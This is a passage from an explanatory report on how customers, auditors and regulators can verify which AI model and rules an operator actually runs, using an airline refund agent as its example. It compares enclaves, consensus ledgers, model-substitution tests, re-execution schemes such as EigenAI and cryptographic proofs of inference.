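| Outsiders can check which model and rules ran | Enclave | The airline publishes 14 rules but runs 13, or a reseller serves a cheaper model | Tests of the model's answers, repeat runs of a sample, the airline's word |
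| An administrator cannot change the gate or take its signing key | Enclave | An employee adds an exception for a friend's bookings and removes it the next morning | A gateway and keys that another team controls |
| No single company can keep two versions of a shared record | Consensus | The airline shows its partner a ledger that lacks a refund in the payment company's copy | Checkpoints that outsiders hold |
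| A shared system keeps running if a minority of companies turns hostile | Consensus | The booking company blocks a partner's refunds during a dispute over fees | Backups and a contractual right to move |

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, and consensus fails if too many companies collude, so the loss is somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Cheaper substitutes make up for part of it.

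### Cheaper protection for data, keys and records

Most operators can rely on a contract, and on auditors who inspect the host's access controls, to keep passenger details from the host. An auditor can confirm that few employees can read a customer's memory. But if one of them copies a conversation, the agent keeps working as before, so the airline may never learn of the breach and never enforce the contract's penalties.

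The airline can also reduce the data that could be copied. A model does not need a card or passport number to explain a cancellation rule, so the service that holds the credentials can keep those numbers on the airline's own machines. This doesn't work for free text, such as a customer's account of a parent's illness, because the model has to read it.

An enclave would protect that text only if the model ran in one too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the large providers' documentation in May and found that they did not offer this. Google and Amazon rent out machines with enclaves, but neither let customers request an attestation for a call to the models they serve. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference. An airline that wants this protection could instead download an open-weight model and run it on a rented machine with a confidential GPU.

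The airline can guard against a dishonest administrator by having a second team run the gate and hold its signing key, and by requiring both teams to approve any change to the rules. A lone employee then can't add an exception. But both teams report to the same management, which could order them to add one.

Enclaves have a similar gap, since somebody has to determine which version of a program is acceptable. In the confidential inference design that Anthropic has published as research, a keyserver does this. An airline administrator who controlled the keyserver could approve an altered gate, and the enclave would protect it just as well as the original. Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run their own keyservers. With or without enclaves, an airline that wants protection from its own administrators has to divide the power to approve changes, so it makes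 sense to do that first.

Outside checkpoints can replace much of what consensus does for a shared record if the companies holding them compare them. Suppose the airline keeps two ledgers, one with a refund and one without. The airline sends a checkpoint of the first to the payment company and a checkpoint of the second to the airline's partner. Each checkpoint matches the ledger its recipient has seen, so neither company can detect the fork alone. They would detect it if they compared checkpoints every night, which takes one 32-byte message.

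By then the money may have moved, and the companies still need a contract or a court to settle who owes what. Consensus would have prevented the second version from becoming final. For refunds of a few hundred dollars between companies that know each other, a day's delay is probably acceptable.

Backups protect well against broken machines but less well against a hostile partner. If the booking company stops processing refunds, the other partners can move to a new system only if they have a recent copy of the data and the right to use it, and the move could take days or weeks. An airline that runs its own agent doesn't have this problem, because no partner needs the agent to keep running against the airline's wishes.

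### Testing which model answered

The model's identity is harder to check because the buyer sees only text. A reseller can advertise an expensive model, serve a cheap one and keep the difference.

Some resellers appear to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. A failed check suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and the failure rate applies only to the offerings tested. The study excluded documented channels such as the large cloud companies, which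 an airline is more likely to use.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive test for such substitutions. The test involves asking a model many times to pick a random number from a list. Models pick some numbers far more often than others, and the pattern differs between models.

Suppose the advertised model outputs 7 in 60 percent of cases and the cheap one in 20 percent. Over 50 requests, the first would output it about 30 times and the second about 10. Chance typically shifts the first count by only 3 or 4, so the two are easy to tell apart. The actual test sends five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. With four advertised models, its result was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time when the service either always used the advertised model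 or replaced it completely. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the reseller in this example sends only one request in five to the cheap model, the expected count falls from 30 to 26, which could easily be chance. More requests help, but the reseller can recognise the test questions and send them all to the real model. The test can also raise false alarms, since for some models even small changes to the settings made an honest service fail.

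A subtler way for a provider to save money is to quantize a model, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it needs less memory. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect this. Classifiers trained to distinguish the text of original and quantized models were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on a large model, but only if most of the answers came from the quantized version. When 20 percent did, the test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

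The substitutions that are hardest to detect may also do the least harm. For example, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2 percent on a broad knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8 percent. An airline can regularly run its own past cases through the service to check whether the agent still handles refunds correctly, although this would not identify the model.

The probability that the model gave to each word it produced is a better signal of its identity. These probabilities are sensitive to small changes in the weights, but the auditor needs a copy of the model to compare them with, and many providers withhold the probabilities, as Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock did in March 2025. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test is reliable against a provider determined to cheat. They consider enclaves the most robust remedy. Enclaves reduced throughput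 by less than 3 percent when their test server handled 64 requests at once, but the provider has to agree to use them.

Signatures from the provider would solve part of the problem at almost no cost. According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google already sign some of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs tool calls, so their own systems can detect whether a customer has changed this material before sending it back. Outsiders cannot use these signatures as proof of origin. If providers signed every answer in a form anyone could verify, a reseller could no longer pass off a cheap model's text as a provider's. But signatures would not reveal whether a provider had swapped its own model.

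### Running the answer again

Re-execution checks particular answers instead of statistical patterns. Someone with the same model runs the same request again and compares the results. On ordinary services this fails even if everyone is honest, because of the same small rounding differences that affect replicas. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with random word choice switched off, and the outputs never exactly matched those of a local copy of the model.

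EigenAI, a system from the blockchain company Eigen Labs, removes these differences. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, fix everything that affects the arithmetic, including the type of GPU, the software versions and the order of additions. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The client signs a request that specifies the model's software, the type of GPU and the seed for random choices.
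2. The provider runs the model and signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the answer. It publishes the receipt along with an encrypted copy of both.
3. For a fixed period, anyone can challenge the answer.
4. After a challenge, a committee runs the request again. Each member checks whether its own answer is identical, byte for byte.
5. If at least two thirds of the committee find a match, the answer stands. Otherwise the provider loses a deposit, and the committee's majority answer replaces the original.

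Disputes can thus be settled by comparing bytes, without judging whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. In the company's tests on H100 GPUs, all 10,000 runs produced matching hashes. Results stayed the same when the number of requests in a batch changed by 20 percent. The fixed arithmetic added about 1.8 percent to the response time, far less than the slowdown in Thinking Machines' unoptimised version. Answers from an A100, an older GPU, never matched those from an H100, so verifiers need the same type of chip that produced the original answer.

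Most requests need no second run, because the threat of one is meant to keep providers honest. Let G be what a provider gains from a false answer, S the deposit it would lose, and π the chance that somebody challenges the answer. Cheating loses money on average if

(1 − π)G − πS < 0, or π > G / (G + S)

If a false answer is worth $400 and the deposit is $39,600, a challenge rate above 1 percent is enough to make false answers unprofitable, assuming every challenge of a false answer succeeds.

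An airline could use the same idea without a blockchain by having an auditor repeat a random sample of its model's answers. If the provider falsifies a share s of them and the auditor repeats n, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For s = 20 percent, the level at which the statistical test failed, repeating 20 randomly chosen answers gives a 99 percent chance of catching at least one altered answer. For s = 1 percent, 300 repeats give a 95 percent chance. But if the provider alters only one answer out of 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including it. Random samples are useful for detecting systematic cheating, but a customer who suspects a particular answer needs the right to have that answer repeated.

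Re-execution requires the model's weights, so outsiders can repeat answers from an open-weight model but need the provider's help to repeat those from Claude or GPT. A second run also repeats the model's mistakes, as identical replicas do. EigenAI's receipts do not yet cover calls to outside tools, which an airline's agent depends on.

Private data is another difficulty because whoever repeats a request has to read it. EigenAI's verifiers decrypt requests only inside enclaves, using a key split among several parties. The vote also assumes that at least two thirds of the committee, weighted by deposits, is honest. EigenAI thus still uses both enclaves and consensus for disputes. Alves and colleagues list the provider among the parties that never see the text, but in the steps they describe, the provider runs the model before encrypting the request, so it could read the request unless it also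 used an enclave.

An airline could hire an auditor under a confidentiality agreement instead of using enclaves and consensus. Customers would then have to trust the auditor, but the auditor would have less reason than the airline to hide a wrong answer.

*TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) relaxes the requirement for identical chips. Its method stores a summary of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a checker running the same model tests whether its own values are close enough. The method made no errors in the paper's experiments, which covered different types of GPU. But the test is statistical, so a dispute can no longer be settled by comparing bytes.

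### Mathematical proofs of an answer

Cryptographic proofs let a customer verify an answer without rerunning the model or trusting a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, to the model's weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it from the customer's prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

These proofs used to be far too slow for large models, but costs have fallen. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters for 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and proofs generally took 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer. At that price, proving all ten model calls in a long conversation would cost 64 cents, little compared with a $400 refund. The customer doesn't have to wait for the proof, since the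 provider can produce it later, or only if someone disputes the answer.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model, so the system suits open-weight models. Each proof is about 141 megabytes, which is fine for an auditor but awkward for a passenger with a phone. The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. On one text collection, this version's most likely next word matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions, so an airline would have to test it as a separate model.

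Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and has proved answers from a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the normal computation. According to Solberg, a proof covers only one word or word fragment of the reply by default, and FlashProve doesn't check random word choices. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times across published systems.

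One kind of proof takes less computation because it checks only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values and then reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while an earlier system needed 388 seconds for a full proof. A single check can miss a falsified value outside that path, so the method is more useful to an auditor who checks many answers than to a customer disputing one refund.

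Ansari's September 2026 estimate that zero-knowledge proofs were five to ten years from use now looks too pessimistic, because it predates FlashProve and Sable. The main obstacle for an airline that wants such proofs today is that none of the four vendors in Ansari's review sold them.

### Who needs the heavy components

Enclaves and consensus are worth their cost when people have reason to distrust a system's operator and no cheaper way to hold it to account. The clearest case is services that promise not to see their users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute all run models on personal data that the company is not supposed to be able to read. A contract or a log can't do much to support this promise, since the company making the promise could also break it. All three services therefore use isolated hardware and attestation,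 so that a user's device can check the server's software before sending anything.

An airline makes no such promise, and its passengers expect it to know where they are flying. A clinic that uses an AI assistant is in between. Its patients let the clinic read their records but may not want the cloud company to read them. Running the assistant in an enclave on a large cloud company's machine would help protect those records, mainly from individual employees of that company.

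Agents from unknown developers are a less obvious case. Suppose a customer's personal travel agent, written by a stranger, asks the airline to cancel a booking. The airline can treat it like any other customer by applying the gate and asking the account holder to confirm. It doesn't need to know which code the agent runs. The customer has more at stake because the agent has access to their card and mailbox. An attestation would help if somebody trustworthy had read the published code. A spending limit on the card would be simpler and would work even if the code had a bug.

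Alves and colleagues expect verifiable answers to be most valuable when an agent's output triggers something irreversible or settles a dispute between parties who distrust each other. Their examples are trading bots that move large sums and automated judges that decide who wins a bet. The refund agent fits this description poorly, because an airline can usually correct a wrong refund and a customer can take a dispute to a court or tribunal.

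Rival firms that share records need consensus if they cannot agree on anyone to keep the ledger, or if the ledger must keep running even when its keeper stops. The airlines could first ask the payment company to keep the refund ledger and send every member a nightly checkpoint. If one airline suspects the payment company of favouring its largest customer, replicas at several companies could stop it from delaying or refusing entries, which checkpoints would not do.

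Regulators face the hardest version of the problem because they can demand documents and inspect buildings but cannot easily see what a developer's machines are running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Developers have their own reason to want verifiable inference. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that it can protect their models from tampering by insiders.

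Even the heavy components would give a regulator only partial assurance. An attestation or proof covers the calculation that the developer presents, and the developer may have other machines. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing deployed AI against several kinds of adversary. The strongest is a state that runs the models itself. Seventeen mechanisms were inadequate against it, and three (enclave attestation, signed tool calls and request rate limits) gave partial protection. These ratings are one author's judgements, but the reasoning behind this result is sound, because a state with its own hardware can avoid the platforms that most of the mechanisms depend on.

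### The case against trusting the operator

The light components are enough only if people can trust the operator to some degree, and Ansari argues that plans for governing AI should not start from that assumption. The same argument applies to the airline, which writes the rules, runs the gate, signs the log and saves money whenever the agent refuses a refund. A check that works only if the airline is honest does not protect the customer from a dishonest one. Ansari rated controls such as output filters and permission rules as adequate only against dishonest deployers with few resources. Only enclave attestation and cryptographic signatures were rated adequate against those with moderate resources.

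The resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied are the best evidence that companies may cheat when customers cannot see what they receive. But those resellers had little to lose. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed before the study ended. An airline has a licence and assets to lose, and an address where customers can reach it. Moffatt won against Air Canada with a screenshot and a small-claims form, and the tribunal did not need to know what software the chatbot used.

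Legal liability works less well when customers don't know they have lost something. An airline could refuse a small share of valid insurance claims, and most of the affected customers might accept the refusal. An enclave would reveal changes to the published code, but not false data that the airline fed to the gate.

An outside auditor could catch this more easily by picking refused requests at random, asking the customers what they had submitted, and comparing their answers with the airline's log. This requires access to the log and the customers' cooperation, and it would miss rare cases. But it tests whether customers received the refunds they were owed, which is what they care about.
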